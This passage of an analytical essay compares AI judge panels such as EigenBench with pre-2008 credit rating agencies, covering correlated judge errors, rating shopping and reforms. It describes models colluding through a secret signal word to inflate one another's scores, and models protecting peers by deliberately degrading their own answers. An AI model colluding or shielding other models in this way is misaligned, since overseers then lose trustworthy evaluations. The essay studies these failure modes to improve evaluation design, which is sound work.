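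Larger panels have given similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes on a measure based on right and wrong answers. On measures that compared the panel with the spread of human opinion, it was equivalent to 2.3 to 6.5 people. This comparison may be fairer for questions of value, where a good panel should perhaps reflect disagreement. People aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

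A panel can still be useful even if it provides only as much evidence as two independent judges. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but identifying that judge required the correct answers, which an overseer scoring kindness doesn't have. Still, nine matching verdicts from related judges are weaker evidence than nine matching verdicts from independent ones.

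Two of Kohli's further tests resemble EigenBench's method. When the judges chose the better of two answers, their effective number was 1.99. When they reasoned step by step before classifying the sentences, φ rose to 0.456 and the effective number fell to 1.94. The reflections that EigenBench's judges write might also make their mistakes more alike. But calculating the effective number for kindness requires first deciding whose judgments of kindness count as correct.

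### Weighting by agreement can reward a shared mistake

In Soumik's experiments, judges from different companies shared a preference for formatted answers. The judges saw pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, four of the five judges preferred the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average.

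Giving more weight to reliable judges can fail when there are no correct answers to check them against, because the method must then estimate reliability from something else, often from how well the judges agree. Suppose that three judges on a panel of five always choose the answer with bullet points, while the other two ignore formatting. All five agree on 150 of 200 pairs. In the other 50, the plain answer is kinder, but the three outvote the two and the panel is wrong. Weighting each judge by how often it agrees with the majority gives the three a weight of 1 each and the two a weight of 0.75 each. Making the same mistake has therefore raised the three judges' share of the total weight from 60% to 67%.

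Kohli tested a more sophisticated method of this kind, the Dawid–Skene algorithm from 1979, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on the sentence pairs but rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on another dataset. Using weights based on the judges' true accuracy raised the result for the sentence pairs only to 72.2%.

EigenBench runs a similar risk if judges that like bullet points also write them, because they will give one another high scores.

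### Judges that can see other opinions

Credit rating agencies can herd because they see one another's ratings. EigenBench's judges don't see one another's verdicts, but some AI evaluations show a judge what others think. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment that may be the closest AI parallel to herding. A model answered a factual question, read the views of six invented people and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six views and once with them. The answer was the same both times, so any systematic change in the ratings came from the judge.

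The answering models tended to follow the crowd. On questions about common misconceptions, their estimated support for a particular wrong claim rose from 14.2% with no crowd to 32.6% when all six people endorsed it. The judges' reactions varied. Adding the crowd raised Mistral 7B's ratings of the same answers when the crowd was right and lowered them when it was wrong. It had the opposite effect on Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, and barely changed Qwen's ratings.

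This isn't evidence of simple herding, because Guerra and colleagues measured whether ratings moved with the correctness of the crowd, not whether the judge sided with it. The judges also saw opinions about the question, whereas a rating agency sees its rivals' ratings. Casu and colleagues came closer by telling judges that 90% of people preferred one of the two answers. On average, the judges kept their original verdict at least 82% of the time, and some of the changes would have happened anyway because judges don't always give the same verdict twice.

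AI judges therefore seem more prone to sharing mistakes from the start than to herding. But an evaluator could change a score by choosing what the judges read, so an overseer should ask for that choice in writing before the test begins.

### Judges that collude

A developer could train its models to put a secret signal in their answers and to favour any answer that contains it. This would work even though EigenBench hides names. Biologists call the equivalent in nature the greenbeard effect, after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one.

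Chang and colleagues tested this by adding zero to five identical "greenbeards", built on GPT 4.1 Mini, to a group of three honest personas (neutral, corporate and Taoist). They instructed the greenbeards to use the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. The greenbeards' scores rose quickly as their number grew, but the honest personas' scores hardly moved, even when the greenbeards outnumbered them five to three. The greenbeards didn't always favour one another as instructed, and Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would let them dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

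Chang and colleagues rescaled the three honest models' scores to keep their average fixed, so the steady scores show that the greenbeards didn't disturb the order of the honest models, but not how much trust the honest models lost as a group. Suppose that the three honest models start with a third of the trust each, which gives each an Elo rating of 1500. If five greenbeards then join and take 80% of the trust, the honest models would fall to 1391 by the ordinary formula, and the greenbeards would get 1543. Rescaling the honest models' shares so that they again add up to 1 would put them back at 1500.

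Collusion can also raise scores more under EigenBench's weighting than under a plain average. Suppose two of six models collude. The four honest judges give the pair a third of their trust, which is its fair share, while the colluding judges give the pair 90% of theirs. A plain average of the judges would give the pair 52% of the trust, but EigenBench would give it 77%, because the pair's inflated scores increase the weight of its own votes. In general, if honest judges give a group a share *a* of their trust and the group gives a share *b* of its trust to outsiders, the group ends up with *a* / (*a* + *b*). A colluding minority can therefore get most of the trust if *b* is smaller than *a*.

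Every model entered in EigenBench is also a judge, so a developer that enters more models gets more votes. In Chang and colleagues' largest run, OpenAI supplied six of the 37 models, while Microsoft and Baidu supplied one each. There is no sign that anyone tried to exploit this, but family preference would help a developer with many models even if nobody planned it. If every family had the 6.7-point average lift that Awuni and colleagues found, a family with one of ten judges would gain about 0.7 points of average support, and a family with six of fifteen would gain about 2.7.

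Models might also protect one another without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by deliberately putting errors in its own responses. A model acting as a judge could do this by inflating another model's mark.

### Which remedies help

Awuni and colleagues recommend that no competing model family should dominate the panel of judges. When they removed all 2,328 verdicts in which a judge on their own balanced panel had assessed its own family, their estimates of the families' strengths stayed the same to four decimal places. This is probably because each family had one judge from its own family on the panel, so the advantages roughly cancelled out. Balance is therefore a reasonable defence against family preference, provided that the judges are about equally biased.

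Using judges from different model families does much less to reduce shared mistakes. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing families did not by itself make errors independent. *SynthAVE* reported a more encouraging result. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a judge from a new family added more than another from a family already on the panel.

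Choosing judges for their differences may work better than choosing them by brand. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that replacing at most two members of the most accurate small panels raised one measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy. However, finding out which judges differ usefully requires human labels.

**Excluding same-family votes** matters most when a developer has several judges. In the example with two colluders among six models, barring judges from voting for their own developer's models cuts the pair's share from 77% to 29%, a little below its fair third. This assumes that the honest models all come from different developers and that judges divide their trust equally among the models they may vote for. A developer would then gain no friendly votes by entering more models. But the rule works only if it is known which models are related,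 and a secret signal could link models from different companies. The rule also leaves other judge effects in place. When Guerra and colleagues removed every same-family rating, none of the open judges changed the direction in which it reacted to the crowd.

To correct for order bias, EigenBench records a tie when a judge's verdicts conflict. When Soumik tried this on questions where one answer was clearly better and the other had superficial appeal, agreement with the correct verdict fell by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.1 for GPT-4o, because correct verdicts turned into ties. The ties can also hide favouritism. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the family lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7, though these pairs were not a representative sample.

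Of these remedies, only human anchors bring in judgment from outside the models. One kind is a set of test items with known answers. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, the average gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers was only 1.59 points, but it grew to 3.30 when the judges could see the correct answer. An auditor could slip such items into a test to find judges that can't tell good answers from bad ones. Questions about values have no answer key, so the items would have to be cases on which nearly everyone agrees.

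The other kind gives people a fixed share of the vote, as Chang and colleagues propose. In the example with two colluders and no exclusion rule, suppose the human judges give the pair its fair third. The pair's share would fall from 77% to 61% if human votes had 20% of the weight, and to 47% if they had half. Human votes can limit the damage, but a small share of the weight won't undo determined collusion.

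*JuryProbe* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that identifies when judges are likely to share an error and sends the claims they accept in those cases to be checked against evidence. An alignment evaluator could do something similar with human reviewers, whose time is expensive. Reviewers should spend most of that time on disagreements, since the majority on Kohli's panel was wrong on 37% of the items that split the judges. They should also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the cases that fooled every judge.

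## Credit ratings before 2008

AI judges on a panel can agree because they share a bias, and their scores will still look precise. Investors had the same problem with credit ratings before 2008. A few agencies dominated the business, they charged the companies whose debt they rated, and laws attached consequences to their ratings.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades run from AAA, the safest, down to C, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) adds a D for debts in default. Grades from AAA to BBB− count as "investment grade", and traders call anything lower "junk". *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a two-year inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that by some accounts three US agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, issue about 98% of all ratings.

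### A relative opinion that people read as a level of safety

Agencies describe ratings as opinions about relative risk. An AAA bond should default less often than an A bond, but agencies don't promise a particular default rate for either grade. In its disclaimer, S&P called its ratings "solely statements of opinion" and told users not to rely on them for investment decisions.

Many investors relied on the ratings anyway, and the agencies gave them reasons to. S&P told Congress in September 2007 that 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had first rated AAA had defaulted, compared with 1.09% of those it had first rated BBB. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the Senate subcommittee that AAA meant the safest type of investment and meant the same thing for every type of product. But Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* that agencies had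 historically rated different products on different scales, and that even the grades of city and company bonds were not comparable. An investor who knew how AAA company bonds behaved couldn't safely assume that an AAA mortgage security would behave the same way.

Until December 2006, Moody's rated securities backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) by comparing each new pool of loans with subprime pools it had already rated, instead of using its mortgage model. If the earlier ratings were too generous, the new one was too. Elo ratings have the same weakness, which is why the four invented AI models kept theirs while all becoming ten times worse.

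### From investors to issuers

Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors by subscription. Around 1970 they switched to the issuer-pays model, charging the companies and banks that sell the debt. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that subscribers could photocopy the ratings and pass them on, so many investors used them for free. Subscriptions also brought in too little to cover markets that were growing larger and more complex. By 2011 agencies that charged issuers accounted for 99% of outstanding ratings.

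The Senate subcommittee compares the issuer-pays model to letting a home seller hire the appraiser the buyer relies on. Yet the agencies were long known for being hard to please. A journalist wrote in 1995 that a company treasurer would probably rank them somewhere between the dentist and a tax audit. Former Moody's analysts told the subcommittee that the culture changed around 2000, when managers began putting market share ahead of accuracy.

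### Rules that turned a grade into a permission

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, created an official status for rating agencies. Only ratings from agencies with this status counted for regulatory purposes, such as setting how much capital a securities dealer had to hold. Moody's, S&P and Fitch were the first to receive the status.

Other rules based on credit ratings limited how much junk debt banks could own and sometimes required them to hold extra capital against it. Money market funds could buy only high-quality debt, and state and federal laws restricted many insurers and pension funds. Legislators reasonably wanted these institutions to hold safe investments, and an agency with expertise and no stake in a bond's price seemed a good judge of safety.

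John Coffee, a law professor, told the Senate in 2008 that agencies sold "regulatory licenses". He argued that issuers would keep hiring an agency even if everyone knew its ratings were inflated, because under the rules many institutions could not buy the debt without them. A rater normally loses customers when people stop believing it, but the rules made this less likely. They also meant that a downgrade could force many holders to sell at once. The mass downgrades of 2007 triggered such sales, according to the Senate subcommittee.

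A minimum rank for AI models in government purchasing would create a similar demand, because developers would need the rank to sell to governments, whether or not anyone believed it measured alignment.

### How a pool of risky loans got an AAA rating

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides the claims into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out everything below it. If a rating agency's model projects that the lowest 30% of the claims will absorb all likely losses, the other 70% can be rated AAA. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool of other securities. Many CDOs were made from BBB tranches of subprime mortgage securities, and most of the resulting debt was rated AAA.

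The bank proposed a structure, the agency commented on it, and the two often negotiated over the details before a committee at the agency voted. According to *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, a 2009 draft that Griffin and Tang later revised and published, banks designing CDOs had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. If the two sides couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency, so an agency that refused the desired rating risked losing most of its fee. S&P generally charged up to $135,000 for a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a CDO.

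Bankers openly threatened to take their business to other agencies. In 2006 a UBS banker who had heard that S&P was tightening its method wrote that UBS might have to use only Moody's and Fitch for its CDOs. In 2004 S&P had lost a large Japanese deal because it required a bigger cushion against losses than Moody's did, and an S&P employee wrote that the agency needed to address this before future deals. Banks also asked Moody's to take demanding analysts off their deals. Yuri Yoshizawa, a senior manager at Moody's, confirmed that she had removed some but said she did so to protect them from abuse.

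The Senate subcommittee follows one CDO, Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, in detail. S&P's analysts complained that the UBS banker on the deal wouldn't model its cash flows as their criteria required. One tranche was failing S&P's test by a hundredth of a percentage point, although an analyst had tried "a lot of ways" to get it through. After another day's work, the analyst found an error that had made the test too harsh, and the tranche passed. The correction may have been valid, but people who look for errors only when a deal fails will mostly find errors that help it pass. S&P rated the top three tranches AAA in April 2007, and by January 2010 all three were in default.

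### Assumptions about house prices and shared defaults

The ratings would have been wrong even if the banks had behaved better, because the rating models were also wrong. Most of the data on subprime loans dated from the mid-1990s onwards, when house prices were rising. Borrowers in trouble could then usually sell the house or refinance, so the data showed little about what would happen when prices fell. A former Moody's manager compared this to forecasting Hawaii's weather from a century of observations in Antarctica. Moody's bought almost no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while its revenue from rating these products more than tripled.

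The models also relied on an assumption about how likely securities were to default together. Suppose that a CDO holds ten mortgage securities, each with a 10% chance of defaulting, and that its top tranche loses money only if at least five default. If the defaults are independent, the top tranche loses money about once in 600 times. If all ten always default together, it loses money once in ten times. The average loss on the pool is the same in both cases, but the top tranche is about 60 times as likely to lose money when the securities default together.

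S&P set the chance of correlated defaults among mortgage securities at 40 out of 100. Richard Gugliada, former head of its CDO group, told the Senate subcommittee that the crisis had shown the figure should have been closer to 80 or 90. Kohli's panel of AI judges had much the same weakness, because the judges' errors overlapped.

CDO ratings added another layer of dependence, because the agencies' CDO models took the existing ratings of the mortgage securities in the pool as inputs without re-examining the securities. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, notes that separate groups within the agencies assessed mortgage securities and CDOs, although the two had very similar structures. An error by the group that rated mortgage securities could pass directly into the CDO ratings.

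### Adjustments beyond the model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often made the AAA tranche larger than its main model implied. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the biggest increases, and those with bigger increases later had more severe downgrades.

According to the 2009 draft, the adjustments added an average of 12.1 percentage points of the deal to the AAA tranche, and 84% of them were upward. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, the agency raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the model allowed about 85%, the agency added almost nothing.

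An analyst may adjust a model's result because they know something it leaves out, rather than as a favour. But Griffin and Tang found that none of the factors they checked, which were the managers' experience, insurance and extra collateral, explained the increases. The adjustments were also associated with worse results later, which we wouldn't expect if they had reflected real strengths.

The draft also reports that only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met the agency's own published limit on the chance of default for that grade. Most of the others met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments, and with the agency's own default standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and would have been worth about a fifth less.

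These results are stronger evidence than the emails. Critics can always pick out the worst emails, but a pattern across 916 deals is harder to dismiss. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts, and Griffin and Tang observe that the SEC had found only a few embarrassing messages among more than two million.

### How badly the top ratings failed

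AAA mortgage securities had a recorded default rate of 0.04% up to September 2007. *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), a summary of the Senate report, states that agencies eventually downgraded to junk more than 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. Heitfield (2017) cites a much lower figure. As of 2009, S&P had downgraded 27% by value of the US mortgage securities from 2005 to 2007 that it first rated AAA. Heitfield's figure measures dollar value instead of the number of ratings, includes securities from 2005, and has an earlier cutoff date.

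Both figures measure downgrades to junk, not defaults. A downgrade to junk means that the agency now sees a substantial risk of default, and some of the downgraded securities kept paying. Still, very few securities rated as almost free of risk should fall to junk within a few years.

Within each deal, however, the ranking was correct. The AAA tranche was always safer than the BBB tranche below it because it took losses later. When house prices fell, both became much riskier, but their order stayed the same. Investors had bought the AAA tranche for its level of safety, which its rank could not guarantee.

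### The arithmetic of shopping

Rating shopping can make a security look safer than it is, even when the raters are honest. Suppose three honest raters assess a security, and each makes an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. If the issuer publishes only the highest rating, the published rating will be too high on average.

The average gap between two such raters is 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard deviations of a single rater's error. Three raters form three pairs, so their gaps add up to about 3.39 standard deviations on average. That total is always twice the distance from the lowest rating to the highest, because the two smaller gaps add up to the largest. The lowest and highest ratings are therefore about 1.69 standard deviations apart on average, and by symmetry the highest is on average half that distance, or about 0.85 standard deviations, above the truth.

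| Honest raters consulted | Average inflation of the best rating, in standard deviations | Chance that a security one standard deviation below the cut-off gets a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |

The same arithmetic would apply to a developer that commissioned three alignment evaluations and published the best. If each evaluation had a standard error of 20 Elo points, a model with a true score of 1490 would get a published score of about 1507 on average, above a cut-off of 1500.

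Shared errors make shopping for ratings less profitable. If half of the variance in each rater's error is common to all three, the best rating is only 0.60 standard deviations too high on average. But the shared part of the error remains, and comparing the ratings cannot reveal it. When raters agree closely, there may therefore have been little to gain from shopping, but the ratings could still be wrong.

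Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) use a model of ratings shopping to explain why a payment system from the 1970s seemed to cause so little trouble until the 2000s. In the model, each agency gives an unbiased forecast and the issuer chooses which ones to publish. Raters of a simple bond nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by choosing. As assets become more complex, the forecasts spread out and the highest one overstates quality by more. If the standard deviation rises from a tenth of a grade to a whole grade, publishing only the highest of three ratings inflates the result by an average of 0.85 of a grade, up from 0.085. Investors who knew how many ratings the issuer had obtained could correct for this inflation, so the explanation requires that many of them didn't know or didn't bother.

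Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though investors paid more for two ratings. Honest rating alone can't explain this, because a tranche with two AAA ratings had passed two tests and should have been safer than one with a single AAA. The result fits better with catering, in which agencies bend their own standards to win business.

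### When reputation restrains a rater

A credit rating agency that inflates a rating earns a fee now but risks losing business later. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modelled this trade-off in 2012. As Bush summarises it, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when investors are more trusting or when the agencies expect less damage to their reputation, and both conditions are more likely in a boom.

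In simplified form, honesty pays for a rating agency if the chance of exposure multiplied by the future profit it would lose is greater than the fee. Suppose an agency could earn $750,000 by inflating a CDO's rating, with a 5% chance of exposure. Fear for its reputation will stop it only if exposure would cost it more than $15 million. In a boom few borrowers default, so bad ratings take longer to come to light. If the chance of exposure falls to 1%, the threshold rises to $75 million.

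Reputation therefore works best when errors show up quickly, investors check for them, and no single fee is large compared with future business. Rules that depend on ratings weaken reputation's influence by guaranteeing agencies some demand. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that competition makes raters care how they compare with rivals but also lowers fees, which makes a good reputation less valuable. A rater may also want investors to see it as tough and issuers to see it as lenient.

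The penalty eventually came when shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70% between January 2007 and January 2009. But managers had been responding to market share, a more immediate measure. In October 2007, Moody's chief credit officer wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". That month, as Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, its CDO managers were asked by email whether they should worry that their market share had slipped to 94% of deals.

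### Did the agencies copy one another?

Matching ratings can look like herding even when agencies reach them independently. Moody's and S&P both relied on data from years of rising house prices, and both underestimated how many mortgages would default together. Relying on such data could have led them to the same error without either copying the other.

Timing can help distinguish these explanations. An agency that is imitating a rival should change its ratings after the rival does, even without new information about the loans, while agencies responding to the same data should change theirs at about the same time, when the data change. Moody's and S&P both began their mass downgrades in July 2007, after mortgage delinquencies had risen sharply. This looks more like a common response to bad news than one agency following the other, although a single episode can't rule out some imitation.

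There is better evidence that the agencies copied one another's leniency. S&P managers discussed changing their CDO criteria in 2004 because of an "ongoing threat of losing deals". A Moody's executive had complained the year before that competitors were easing their standards to gain market share. An agency in this position has a reason to ease its own standards if it knows that a rival will give the rating, even if it doesn't believe the rival is right.

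Hiding raters' verdicts from one another, as EigenBench does with its judges, can prevent imitation but doesn't address shared data. Sangiorgi and Spatt warn that common methods can endanger the whole financial system even when there are several sources of ratings and no rules depend on the ratings. An overseer of AI evaluations would need to ask what data and models the evaluators share, as well as whether they have seen one another's results.

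### The case for letting issuers pay

Bush calls the issuer-pays model the root cause of the agencies' conflicts of interest, but also says it lets everyone see a rating at the same time, including small investors who could not afford a subscription. Issuers have a reason to pay for public ratings because better-informed buyers may pay more for their debt.

Under issuer-pays, companies also give the agencies confidential information, and until 2010 an exemption from the SEC's disclosure rules made this easier. Ratings before 1970 did no better than other measures of risk because they drew on the same public facts. An evaluator of AI models may need similar cooperation to test a system before its release. But a paying client can still withhold what the rater asks for, as the Vertical deal shows.

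Charging investors also creates conflicts of interest. Sangiorgi and Spatt argue that a rating agency that sells information to investors gains if market prices reveal less of it, because the information is then worth more to subscribers. Investors who already own a bond also don't want it downgraded.

Sangiorgi and Spatt also distinguish between bias from issuers choosing among ratings and bias from agencies inflating them. Requiring disclosure of every preliminary rating would remove the first bias, even if issuers kept paying the agencies. It would not stop an agency from inflating its ratings to win the next deal, so some later reforms tried to change who chooses the rater.

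Pressure to win deals can distort ratings, even when another department of the same agency is more cautious. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the department that rated new CDOs with the one that monitored them afterwards. The two departments had different financial incentives. The department rating new deals made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded later. The staff who made more cautious assumptions did not set the initial ratings.

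## Reforms that changed who pays or chooses the rater

Credit rating agencies that charge issuers have a reason to please them, so the obvious reform is to have investors pay again. How much that would help depends on how much issuer fees loosened ratings. The 1970s offer a good test because Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P waited until July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same corporate bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

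Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in company finances can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P also became more generous only where it had a stronger incentive, on bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

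The effect was small. In a 2011 summary of their work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved it roughly $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Griffin and Tang estimated that CDO tranches rated AAA deserved BBB on average, a gap many times larger. Issuer fees seem to have inflated the ratings of simple bonds modestly, and something else must also have inflated the ratings of complex ones.

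*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same episode. It reports that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after they adopted issuer fees. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings were too harsh because it had too little information, and they rose when issuers began to share more. Both accounts can be true, since an agency can learn more about its clients and still give overly generous ratings to the most valuable ones.

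### A small agency that charged investors

Egan-Jones, a small US rating agency, built its business on selling ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating...*, studied how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones began rating it too. According to a CFA Institute (2014) digest of the study, which covered 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in a standard estimate of each firm's default risk, and its downgrades moved share prices more than before.

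S&P seems to have responded to Egan-Jones's coverage only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Xia concludes that S&P was worried about its reputation. An agency that rates a firm A looks careless if a rival has already published BB and the firm then fails. Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover, and it might have chosen them just as news about them was increasing. But if that were the whole explanation, S&P should also have responded where Egan-Jones's rating was higher.

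The rated companies may also have changed their behaviour. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their firm.

Adding a rival that charged issuers had the opposite effect. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied Fitch's growth into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch gained market share in an industry, the two older agencies gave higher ratings there, and their ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. Unlike Egan-Jones, which competed for readers who wanted warnings, Fitch competed for issuers, who could take their business to whichever agency rated them most favorably.

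Policymakers have often assumed that more competition would be enough to fix ratings. In 2006, Congress passed a law meant to increase the number of credit rating agencies. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) cites critics who say that competition to supply inflated ratings has increased since then. Having several firms available to score AI models would also be no safeguard if developers chose which firm to use.

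### What investor-paid raters don't know

A rater hired by the issuer gets to see more information than one paid by investors, which weakens the case for charging investors. The issuer's rater typically signs a confidentiality agreement and then reads budgets, forecasts and loan contracts, visits the company and questions its executives. Egan-Jones, which investors paid, had to rely largely on public information.

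Huang, Kraft and Wang tested whether that access matters in *Credit Rating Agencies and Accounting Fraud Detection*. They studied 177 cases of accounting fraud between 1999 and 2018 at companies rated by both S&P and Egan-Jones. On average, S&P's first downgrade or other negative action came 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's. This is evidence against the view that only the payer matters, because a company committing fraud has a strong reason to want a lenient rater.

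The practical gain was modest, though. In an article about the study, Huang and Wang report that a statistical model using other warning signs classified firms correctly only 54% of the time. Adding S&P's negative actions increased correct classifications by 2.5%, and adding Egan-Jones's increased them by about 1%.

Neither payment model is clearly better on ordinary accuracy. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Because the comparison included only one investor-paid agency, it is hard to separate the effect of the payment model from the quality of the firm, but S&P and Fitch evidently differed in accuracy even though both are issuer-paid.

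Investors also have a stake in ratings, since a high rating benefits those who hold a bond (a long position) and a low one benefits those betting against it (a short position). According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in January 2013 for falsely stating that it didn't know which positions its subscribers held. On at least three occasions, information about a client's position had reached Sean Egan, the main analyst.

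In a follow-up experiment, business students played the analyst. All of them saw the output of a credit model. Those told that an important client was long gave higher ratings, and those told that it was short gave lower ones. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated and likely to notice it. Students aren't professional analysts, but the SEC case suggests that professionals face the same temptation.

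It is also unclear whether investor-paid agencies can grow large enough to discipline issuer-paid ones. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models direct competition between the two. The investor-paid agency produces more accurate ratings but never dominates, partly because investors who don't subscribe benefit from those who do. In the model, its work even makes society worse off, because two agencies pay to discover the same facts. That conclusion barely allows for the benefit Xia found, which came from S&P improving its own ratings in response to an investor-paid competitor.

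### Ratings that stayed too high when no fees were at stake

Lucas's more radical objection is that if issuer fees caused the inflation, ratings should have become accurate once there were no fees to win. Sales of new subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008. By then S&P was under intense public scrutiny and had strong reason to correct its old ratings.

S&P was slow to correct its ratings. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS named 292 bonds that they expected to lose at least some principal. S&P still rated a third of these investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, the analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything. S&P rated 39 of these investment grade at the time. All 257 later lost everything.

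Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better. Because issuers paid fees and rules depended on ratings, the agency had been able to earn money for decades without being good at credit analysis, and by 2008 it was no longer good at it. A new payment system would remove the incentive to inflate ratings but wouldn't make the analysts more skilled.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that a rater can stay wrong after the incentive that made it wrong has gone. S&P had no new subprime fees to earn, but it had other reasons to be slow to downgrade. The same banks brought it other business, and each downgrade meant admitting that the original rating had been wrong. Lucas also draws on UBS research that he helped to write, but its forecasts turned out to be right, so his involvement does little to excuse S&P. He would keep issuer fees but require agencies to balance them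 with income from research sold to investors, who would stop buying it if it were poor.

An overseer of AI evaluations would have to check evaluators' competence separately from their independence, because an evaluator with no ties to any developer may still be bad at measuring alignment.

### Taking ratings out of federal rules

The US Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. To remove the source of demand for inflated ratings, Section 939A required every federal agency to find its rules that relied on credit ratings and replace those references with another standard of creditworthiness. Bank regulators, for example, now call a security investment grade if its issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments, and the bank must judge this itself.

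The reasoning follows Coffee's point about regulatory licences. Lucas adds that regulated institutions may prefer inflated ratings, which let them hold less capital or buy riskier assets with higher returns, so nobody in the deal complains. Without the rule, investors have a reason to care whether the rating is right.

According to Lucas, credit ratings no longer appear in US bank regulation, the rules on registering and selling securities, or insurers' capital rules for mortgage-backed securities. But Bush reports that Moody's, S&P and Fitch still accounted for 95.1% of outstanding ratings in 2019. Section 939A doesn't apply to private contracts or funds' own guidelines, which often refer to ratings.

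It doesn't bind state insurance regulators either, and US insurers still use ratings to set the capital they hold against many other investments. Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and similar lenders make outside the banks and public markets, is now a large part of those investments. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports on a study that found ratings used in this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate risk. Egan-Jones, now active in this market, issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to Stenlund's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (2026). That is about one rating per analyst every two working days, so the reputation for independence the firm earned elsewhere doesn't guarantee that its private-credit ratings are careful.

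Section 939A took ratings out of rules, which removed one bad reason for wanting a rating, but it did not settle who should judge investments instead. A bank that judges its own investments has a conflict of interest at least as obvious as the rating agency's. Regulators can write a formula, but banks will design securities to suit it.

### Sharing data with agencies nobody hired

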